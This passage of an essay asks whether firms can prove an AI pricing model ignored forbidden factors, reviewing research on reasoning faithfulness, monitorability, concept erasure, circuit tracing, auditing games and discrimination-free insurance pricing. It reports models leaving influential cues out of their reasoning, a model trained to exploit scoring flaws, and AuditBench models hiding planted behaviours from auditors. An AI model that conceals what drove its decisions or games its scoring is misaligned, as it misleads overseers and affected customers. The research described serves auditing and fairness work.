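A firm with a conventional pricing model might use a language model only to put the reasons into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this by giving language models the SHAP values for another model's decision. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable outcome, the language model sometimes invented a reason. This happened in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out protected attributes such as gender, but in 6 when it included them. A cautious firm would probably get more invented reasons because it would leave these attributes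 out.

### Newer models

Disclosure has improved within some model families. In Young's tests, the rate at which DeepSeek's models acknowledged cues rose from 74.8% in the older model to 89.9% in the newer one, and Qwen's rate rose from 56.3% to 68.3%. A model's parameter count was a poor predictor of its rate.

Tests of more recent commercial models are less encouraging. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models a simple cue towards a wrong answer. Every model gave that answer without mentioning the cue more often than it gave the same answer when there was no cue. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.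 Anthropic, however, judged in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected its later behaviour well. With no steady trend to rely on, a firm would have to test the version it uses.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Most of these cues are so simple that a model can act on them without writing anything down. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs where a model could not use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

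METR also had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases where it had and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others. It did nearly as well on simple clues, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them. However, the problems were too hard for the models to solve without a clue, so reasoning that relied on one probably looked suspicious. It is much easier to write a plausible reason for an $11 delivery charge than a plausible solution to one of these problems.

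Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern in newer models. When a cue required a calculation, it raised the rate of unacknowledged wrong answers by at most 5 points. But models differ in which calculations they need to write out. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps, while most others could not.

A model that receives the line "spent $4,000 last year" can add $2 to the price without mentioning the customer's spending, much as it can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it. The increase takes no calculation, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. The written reasoning would be more informative if the model had to work out the forbidden information, for instance by estimating a household's income from 200 old orders.

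### Admissions and silence

A mention of past spending in the model's recorded reasoning is much stronger evidence that it affected the price than the lack of a mention is evidence that it didn't. Suppose past spending affects 100 of 1,000 prices, and the reasoning mentions it for 25 of those 100, which matches the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for 9 of the other 900. Past spending then affected 25 of the 34 prices with a mention and 75 of the 966 without one.

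| Written reasoning | Prices | Affected by past spending | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions past spending | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Does not mention it | 966 | 75 | 7.8% |

When the model's stated reasons mention past spending, the chance that it affected the price rises from 10% to 74%, but when they don't, the chance falls only to 7.8%. If the model mentioned past spending in 90 of the 100 affected cases, the chance without a mention would fall to 1.1%, but 10 customers would still have paid an affected price and their records would not show it.

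A model can mention a factor that made no difference, so an admission isn't conclusive either. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one type of cue in 59% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, but only 63% of its mentions came from such cases. An expert who finds an admission should therefore change the customer's past spending in the model's input and check whether the price changes.

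Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics infer too much when a model's explanation omits a cue that influenced its answer. A short text can't describe everything a large network computes, so the explanation may be incomplete rather than false. They sampled many responses to the same question and checked whether at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was nearly 90% for one small model. When the cue was hidden in data tags or visual markings, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance.

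We would expect a 90% chance over 16 attempts if each response had about a 13% chance of mentioning the cue. This helps an investigator, who can rerun a disputed price 16 times and look for a mention of a prohibited factor, but it does little for the firm, which has one record for each price. Even if Zaman and Srivastava are right that the record is merely incomplete, it can't show that a price rested "solely" on permitted factors.

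AI developers who monitor their own models can accept some omissions in the models' stated reasoning, because every problem they catch is a gain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than reading its outputs and actions alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI measures whether a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, because complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. But a firm with the burden of proof has to worry about the problems its monitor misses.

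The delivery firm could still search its own records for mentions of past spending and fix the model before anyone complains. It should not train the model to avoid such mentions, because the model might learn to leave past spending out of the text while still using it. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on written reasoning so that it stays informative. A model might also hide a factor simply because it was instructed to. To test their method, which compares a model's decisions on paired applications, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method exposed 34 of the 40 hidden biases.

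### Stated reasons and cost studies

American Motors won with a cost study it began after the complaint, but the FTC's accountant could check that study against the underlying staff records. A model's written reasons may have the advantage of predating the dispute, but they aren't based on comparable measurements.

Asking the model to explain an old price after a complaint is worse, because the model writes a new explanation that may not match its original reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted thoughts into models' private reasoning, such as a decision not to mention Lincoln. The thoughts shaped the answers, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible ones only 35.3% of the time and extreme ones only 5.1% of the time.

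An auditor also shouldn't test only the factors that the text mentions, because any factor it omits would then go unchecked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that this kind of audit gives a model an incentive to leave factors out, and that reserving a small part of the audit for checks that don't depend on the text removes the incentive. Of 100 reruns, for example, the auditor might use 90 to test distance and time of day, which the text mentions, and 10 to test other fields in the customer's record, including past spending. Experiments with five language models were consistent with this, although the models responded reliably to the incentive only when the researchers stated it explicitly.

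Written reasons satisfy the demand for evidence about the individual customer more clearly than the other four, since the firm can save a separate text for every price. They seldom account for the whole difference in price, and they don't measure what each factor contributed. For example, "10 km away" and "the evening rush" don't show how much each added to the $11. The cue tests also showed why written reasons are weak evidence of what caused the price. An outsider can easily read the text but can check it only by rerunning the model with changed inputs, and the firm could provide the results of those reruns without the text.

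## Examining a model's internal workings

A model's written reasons can leave out a factor that its internal calculations used, so some researchers examine the calculations directly. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations and recalculates them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change these numbers. If the delivery firm's model added $2 for heavy past spending, it must have used some of these activations to calculate the increase.

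### Present or used

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. Suppose the firm records the activations for 10,000 orders and trains a probe that distinguishes heavy spenders from light ones with 90% accuracy. The activations contain information about past spending, but that information may have no effect on the price. A language model that reads a customer's whole file will probably represent much of what the file contains, including facts it never uses.

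To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing or removing that part of the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Probes and interventions can highlight different layers. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing information, tested how the language model BERT uses parts of speech. Probes had detected parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but removing this information did the most damage in layer 11, near the end of the model.

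Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, whose definition of a proxy came up earlier, require both presence and use. They split a program into an intermediate calculation p₁, the possible proxy, and the rest, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as one of its inputs. They measure presence by the association between the result of p₁ and the forbidden factor, on a scale from 0, for no relationship, to 1, when each determines the other. They measure use by influence, the chance that one person's outcome changes when the intermediate result comes from another person instead:

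influence = Pr[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ],

where *x* and *x′* are two people drawn at random.

A bank could favour white applicants without a visible gap in its offer rates. In mostly white postcodes, it would offer loans to applicants who are keen to borrow. Elsewhere, it would offer them only to applicants with little interest in borrowing, who will probably decline. If half the applicants in each type of area are keen, the bank makes offers to 50% of both groups, and an outsider who compares offer rates finds no gap. But one step inside the program sorts postcodes by race. If postcode predicts race perfectly and half the applicants live in each type of area, that step's result has an association of 1 with race. Replacing one applicant's result with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the step's influence is 0.5.

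Datta and colleagues use a similar scheme to argue for looking inside the program. They also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements. Their search method checks every step of simpler models, such as decision trees, and finds every proxy whose association and influence exceed chosen levels. A person must then decide which of those proxies are acceptable.

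The search can still miss a large effect made up of many small ones. If 200 calculations each add 1 cent to a heavy spender's price, together they add $2, but a search for single calculations that add at least 5 cents would find none of them. This is a serious problem for neural networks, which compute their outputs through a huge number of small steps. Few of these steps correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers need other ways to find the parts that matter.

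### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a given class of methods can no longer read a chosen attribute from them. The LEACE method does this for linear readouts, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. *LEACE* proves that linear readouts have nothing to work with exactly when every group has the same average activations. To erase past spending, the edit must therefore give heavy and light spenders the same averages. LEACE finds the smallest change that does so:

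r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here *x* is the list of activations for one customer and μ is its average over all customers. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with past spending, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

After the edit, no linear readout has a lower average error than one that ignores the activations and makes the same guess about everybody. This is a mathematical guarantee that holds for all the standard measures of error used in training and covers even readouts that nobody has tried. In practice, however, the firm has to estimate the averages from a sample of customers.

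Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose one activation is always 0 for light spenders, and is 2 for half of the heavy spenders and −2 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does not change this activation. But its square is 0 for every light spender and 4 for every heavy one. Neural networks can compute non-linear functions such as squares, so a later layer could recover whether someone is a heavy spender. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear readout without damaging other information, unless somebody knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

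Differences can also cancel out across a firm's customers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing an attribute over all cases from erasing it within each category of the task. For example, an activation might average 3 for heavy spenders and 1 for light spenders among nearby customers, and the reverse among distant customers. If the four groups are equal in size, heavy and light spenders both average 2 overall, so LEACE again changes nothing. A model that treats near and distant deliveries differently could still charge heavy spenders more for both.

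*LEACE* reports a test in which a classifier had to identify people's occupations from BERT's activations on their short biographies. After LEACE edited the activations, linear classifiers could guess gender no better than chance, and accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. Some gap remained because LEACE equalises the average activations of men and women across all occupations, not within each one.

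When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 15.8 points. A firm that retrains its model every month would therefore have to remeasure the gap each time, even if it kept the erasure in place.

### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related edit on hiring decisions. They gave language models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

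They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required high selectivity.

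Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about welcoming people from all backgrounds might be causing the gaps. They deleted those remarks, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of the signal in its reasoning for any of them.

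To edit the models, Karvonen and Marks first calculated average activations for each group, using a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that represents race or gender. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is *b*. As a model read a résumé, they changed its activations *v* at every layer and every word:

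v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the two groups average 4 and −2 along the race direction, the midpoint is 1. Candidates at 5 and −3 both move to 1, and the rest of their activations stay the same.

This edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. It always cut the gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé signalled race only through a college, such as Morehouse, whose students are mostly Black. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In settings with no bias to correct, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

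This is a very good result for an employer that wants to treat applicants more fairly, and much better than the written instructions achieved. But if the employer has to prove that race played no part, it would still have to explain the remaining gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 1 percentage point means 100 more interviews for one group. Some of that could be chance, but the average could also hide larger effects that cancel out, as it did in the name swaps described earlier. The edit covered only two racial groups and two genders, so it does not rule out bias by age or disability.

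### Features that people can read

Concept erasure works only if researchers name the attribute in advance and collect labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders can reveal factors that nobody thought to look for. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing:

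x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each *vᵢ* is a feature, *fᵢ* is how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. Most features are inactive for any given input. The last term, ε, is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to repair an occupation classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by detecting gender. They found 67 features that contributed to its answers and read samples of text in which each was active. They judged that 55 of them, including some that promoted words associated with women, had nothing to do with occupation, and switched those off.

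They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matched gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

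If gender had no effect, the classifier's answer would match the person's gender about 50% of the time. The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender, and switching off the features removed nearly all of gender's effect. Marks and colleagues did this without using any balanced data to choose the features. A firm whose old prices all reflect past spending would similarly have no prices unaffected by it to learn from.

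The method depends on people labelling the features correctly. In a dispute over the delivery firm's prices, one expert might say that a feature represents narrow streets, and another that it represents wealthy districts. If both descriptions apply to the same addresses, reading more examples won't show which expert is right.

The leftover term ε is a bigger obstacle to proof. It accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia-70M's activations, and nobody can interpret it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained more specialised autoencoders for the same occupation task and found additional features in what a general autoencoder had left unexplained. This reduced the leftover term, but also showed that it had contained information the classifier was using.

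### Tracing one answer through the model

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to show how features combine to produce a particular answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement model that uses readable features in place of much of the original model's calculation. For a given prompt, the method graphs which features activated which others on the way to the answer. Researchers can then change a feature in the original model to check whether the graph was right.

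Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the model activating features for Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The replacement showed that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer, whereas a probe might have shown only that the activations contained information about Texas.

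The replacement model is an imperfect copy. In tests on a small language model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time, on prompts selected to be neither too easy nor too hard for the original. To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models agree exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained computation behind these corrections "dark matter". On average, readable features accounted for 80% of the influence in the graphs by a lenient measure, and 61% by a stricter one that favours complete explanations.

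The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose option B because of features attached to that option, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. Similarly, a graph of a delivery price might show that the price came from one line in the customer's file, but not why the model relied on that line.

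Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they described only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One of their cases shows why a small omission can matter. They studied a version of the model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One flaw rewarded recipes that contained chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, and ordinary cooking features contributed more. Yet when the researchers suppressed the flaw features, the answer changed to vegetables. If a forbidden factor contributed as weakly to a price, an expert who simplified the graph by dropping weak connections might remove the one that decided the outcome.

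### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Two experts could also trace the same model correctly and reach different conclusions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. Both methods always give the same answers, so only the internal steps can show which one a network uses.

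Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, which made some 45,500 explanations in total, most of which contradicted one another. They repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, and no network had exactly one explanation. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

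Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and they acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, which is some reason to hope that the problem is smaller in models that perform more tasks. The researchers also point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it.

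That answer would satisfy an engineer and sometimes a court. If none of the valid explanations of a price involved past spending, the choice among them would not matter. The choice becomes a problem when one explanation involves parking time and another involves household income. In a large model, the firm cannot list all the explanations to show that none involves household income.

### Searching for an unknown factor

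A firm that has to prove it relied "solely" on permitted factors must rule out influences that nobody has named. The closest experiments are auditing games, in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring system.

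Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most had learned not to disclose it. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Adding the most effective tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

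None of the tools that examined activations did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 points, partly because misleading results distracted the investigator. Sparse autoencoders helped expose one model's scepticism about AI regulation, which the investigator found in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without. With another model, they correctly pointed to programming contests, but the investigator did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

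One planted behaviour resembles a discriminatory price. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model write the user's messages. The model then wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test.

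The delivery firm has an advantage over this investigator because it already knows to look for past spending. Better investigators may also make more use of the same tools. But the value of a clean audit depends heavily on how often audits find a forbidden factor when the model uses one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model uses a forbidden factor and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find the factor 58% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 9.5%. If they would find it 22% of the time, the average in *AuditBench* for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16%.

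By contrast, a single successful intervention is enough to show that a model uses a forbidden factor. If suppressing a feature for past spending lowers the price by $2, the model used past spending, even if we understand little else about it. Lindsey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety. They think their method could catch some dangerous behaviour, but that finding none would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing the model is safe.

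### The optimists' case

Researchers have made quick progress on several of these problems. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches large collections of text for consistent behaviours in a model and produces a circuit to explain each one, without hand-labelled data. Marks and colleagues had to examine 67 features themselves, so such automation would be essential for a model with millions of features.

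*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a newer method to repeat their repair of the occupation classifier. It reports accuracy on occupations that matched theirs and in some cases slightly exceeded it. The repaired classifier's answers matched people's gender close to 50% of the time, as they would if gender had no effect.

An auditor may also need to examine less of a model than its size suggests. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's most likely outputs. That would narrow the search for whatever produced an $11 price. It would not show that the rest of the model had no effect, because a part that reproduces the usual answer could still get the price wrong for the few customers for whom it depends on something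 else.

Optimists can also point out that a firm doesn't need to understand everything in a model to remove a particular influence. Karvonen and Marks derived their edit from artificial examples, and it still worked on real résumés and on college names. Lindsey and colleagues think that work on their method's known weaknesses can make it explain enough for a safety audit. This seems plausible for a narrow task such as pricing deliveries, where the firm can choose a small model and limit its inputs. It is harder to believe for a large general-purpose model, which has many more ways to represent the same fact.

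### The unexplained part of a price

Internal interventions give stronger evidence of cause than written reasons or attribution, because the expert changes the calculation and observes the effect. They can also expose a step that sorts customers by a forbidden factor, as in the bank's scheme. A comparison of outcomes would miss that step. Like the other tests, internal interventions can't establish that the firm set a postcode surcharge honestly, so it would still need its parking records.

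The hardest demand for these methods to meet is that evidence cover the whole difference in price. Suppose readable features explained 80% of the $3 difference between an $11 price and an $8 one, leaving 60 cents unexplained. (The scores Ameisen and colleagues report measure influence within a graph, so they don't translate directly into money.) The unexplained 60 cents could come from anything in the customer's file, including past spending, whereas everyone knew what the disputed items in Sylvania's cost study were.

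Circuit tracing does at least report how much it leaves unexplained, unlike attribution, whose shares always add up to the full $3.

A traced graph describes one customer's price, which is what Clark wanted from the Chicago dairies, but it partly measures a replacement for the firm's model. The edits to hiring models and occupation classifiers act on the original models, but their published results are averages over groups. An employer would have to rerun each candidate's application with and without the edit to learn whether race had affected the result.

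Checking any of this requires access to the model's activations. In May 2025, Anthropic publicly released its tracing tools, which work on popular models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). If a retailer used such a model, an opposing expert could download it and repeat the analysis. A small grocer that rents a closed model can't offer an opposing expert that option, and may not be able to run the analysis itself.

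## Building a model that cannot use forbidden factors, and proving it

Tracing the inside of a finished model leaves part of each price unexplained. A firm can avoid some of that difficulty by restricting the model before it sets any prices, most simply by leaving out the forbidden factor. If the delivery firm's model never receives past spending, and the firm calculates none of the other inputs from it, then changing a customer's spending record can't change the price. This proves non-interference for every possible customer without any test runs, but it doesn't prove that the prices are free of proxies.

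### What a model learns when a factor is missing

Suppose the firm's staff used to charge $2 per kilometre, plus $4 for anyone who had spent heavily in the past. Equal numbers of customers live 1, 2 and 3 km from the depot. Heavy spenders make up 25% of customers at 1 km, 50% at 2 km and 75% at 3 km, so their share rises by 0.25 per kilometre. The firm deletes the spending records and fits a linear model to the old prices, with distance as the only input. The best the model can do is predict the average old price at each distance:

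average price = 2 × km + 4 × (share of heavy spenders)
= 2 × km + 4 × 0.25 × km
= 3 × km.

The model charges $3 per kilometre, while the staff charged $2. The extra dollar is the old surcharge for heavy spending, which everyone now pays according to distance. A light spender 3 km away and a heavy spender 1 km away both used to pay $6. Now the light spender pays $9 and the heavy spender pays $3. The model satisfies non-interference even though a third of its distance charge comes from the forbidden factor.

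The same arithmetic applies to any linear model with one input left out. The learned charge equals the original charge plus the missing factor's effect times the rate at which that factor changes with distance. The error disappears only if the missing factor had no effect on old prices or doesn't vary with distance. Adding more permitted inputs can increase the error, because together they may predict past spending better than distance alone does.

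Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the general form. Let m(x, d) be the average price or cost for people with permitted characteristics *x* and forbidden characteristic *d*. A model that sees only *x* learns

m(x) = Σ m(x, d) P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *d*. P(d | x) is the probability that someone with characteristics *x* has the forbidden characteristic *d*, so the model makes this guess implicitly even if nobody programmed it to.

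The problem also occurs in real insurance data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a motor insurance portfolio in which standard models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect.

### Averaging the forbidden factor out

The remedy looks odd at first, because it puts the forbidden factor back in. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for models that assign prices or eligibility, and tested it on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm and colleagues later developed essentially the same method for insurance and supplied its mathematical justification. The firm fits the model with the forbidden factor included, so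 that the factor's effect doesn't leak into the other inputs. It then averages the factor out, using the same weights for everybody:

h(x) = Σ m(x, d) P(d).

The only change from the previous formula is that P(d), the share of all customers with characteristic *d*, replaces P(d | x). The formula no longer guesses a customer's spending from their address or anything else.

In the delivery example, the model with both inputs recovers the staff's rule of $2 per kilometre plus $4 for heavy spenders. Half of all customers are heavy spenders, so

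h = ½ × (2 × km + 4) + ½ × (2 × km) = 2 × km + 2.

| Pricing rule | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | Average for light spenders | Average for heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's old prices | $2 or $6 | $4 or $8 | $6 or $10 | $3.33 | $8.67 |
| Spending left out | $3 | $6 | $9 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Spending averaged out | $4 | $6 | $8 | $5.33 | $6.67 |

The distance charge is back to $2, and everyone pays the same additional $2. The firm earns an average of $6 per delivery under all three rules.

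That average sometimes changes. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health insurance figures, in which women claim more often and make up 85% of smokers but only 45% of customers. An insurer that ignores gender expects 0.229 claims from each smoker, partly because it treats smoking as a sign of being a woman. Averaging gender out lowers that figure to 0.200 and raises the figure for non-smokers to 0.184. The insurer then expects 110.77 claims in total, but customers made 112, so it would lose money. It can correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average. No correction is needed when the factors' effects add together, as in the delivery example.

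Heavy spenders still pay $1.33 more on average after the remedy, because they tend to live farther away. The method removes the proxy effect of distance but keeps its legitimate effect. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, gives an example in which the protected characteristic has no bearing on claims once the permitted factors are known. A price based only on those factors is free of proxy discrimination, yet it fails three popular tests of fairness between groups. One of these tests requires prices to be statistically independent of the protected characteristic. Under that test, an insurer would have to drop a valid risk factor that happened to correlate slightly with the protected characteristic among its own customers, while a competitor with different customers could keep it.

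A firm that tries to satisfy both ideals may have to set prices that don't match cost. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich prove in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) that an insurer can make the mix of groups in its price classes only so similar while still charging everyone exactly their own risk-based price. To make the mix more similar than that, it must charge some people more or less than their risk warrants. A seller that must justify its price differences by cost therefore has a legal reason to do no more than average out the forbidden factor.

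### Where the remedy fails

The method needs data that the law restricts. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that customers may find it intrusive if an insurer asks about religion or sexual orientation so that it can disregard the answer. IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that states complying with privacy laws such as the EU's have barred the statistical models that profile jobseekers from including gender, age or ethnicity. In the *Iowa Law Review*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz suggest, among other options, that legislators could instead require firms to collect data on protected groups and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

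A firm could also leave the forbidden data with somebody else. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025), a trusted third party holds a version of each customer's protected characteristic with random errors added for privacy. The insurer sends the third party the permitted data and the claims, and the third party trains the model and returns the averaged prices. The paper gives statistical guarantees for the results, even if the third party doesn't know the error rate. A grocer could use a similar arrangement for spending records, but New York's bill forbids retaining personal data to facilitate surveillance pricing, so it might be hard to find anyone willing to hold them.

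The remedy also needs both light and heavy spenders at every distance. If only heavy spenders lived 3 km away, the firm couldn't tell from the old prices what a light spender there would have paid. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records whether a customer attended a girls' college or a boys' college. It has no data on men from girls' colleges, so it may have to drop the college from the model. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that Pope and Sydnor's method may be of limited use when groups differ a lot in their other characteristics, because the model must then extrapolate, and that common machine-learning techniques made this problem worse.

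Retraining a model on the firm's own prices creates a further problem, because those prices may already contain the proxy. In the delivery example, suppose the firm left past spending out last year, so everyone now pays $3 per kilometre. This year it learns about the remedy, restores the spending records and fits a new model to last year's prices. Heavy and light spenders at the same distance paid the same, so the new model shows no effect of spending. Averaging spending out therefore changes nothing, and the firm still charges $3. It could detect the proxy only from the staff's original prices.

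Insurers largely avoid this trap because their models predict claims, which are actual costs. The delivery firm could do the same by fitting its model to drivers' time and fuel instead of old prices. If it measured a cost of 40 cents per kilometre, that figure would replace both the $3 and the $2. If heavy spenders still cost more to serve for some reason the firm hasn't recorded, it would also need the averaging step.

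### Models that people can read

A judge can't see any of this in a model with millions of parameters, but could in a short formula. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that firms should design models people can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. For pricing, the natural candidate is an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

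price = base charge + f₁(distance) + f₂(order size) + f₃(parking time).

The difference between two customers' prices is then exactly the sum of the differences on each curve. If distance costs 40 cents per kilometre and parking 25 cents per minute, a customer with 8 more kilometres and 4 more minutes of parking pays $4.20 more, of which $3.20 is for distance and $1.00 is for parking. The firm can compare each amount with its wage and fuel records.

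A readable pricing rule may not show where its charges came from. A rule of $3 per kilometre is easy to read, but it doesn't show that $1 of the charge comes from past spending. Morton's discount schedule was just as easy to read, and Morton still lost. With a readable model, though, someone can notice that $3 is far above the measured cost of 40 cents and correct that one number. Correcting a single charge in a large neural network is much harder.

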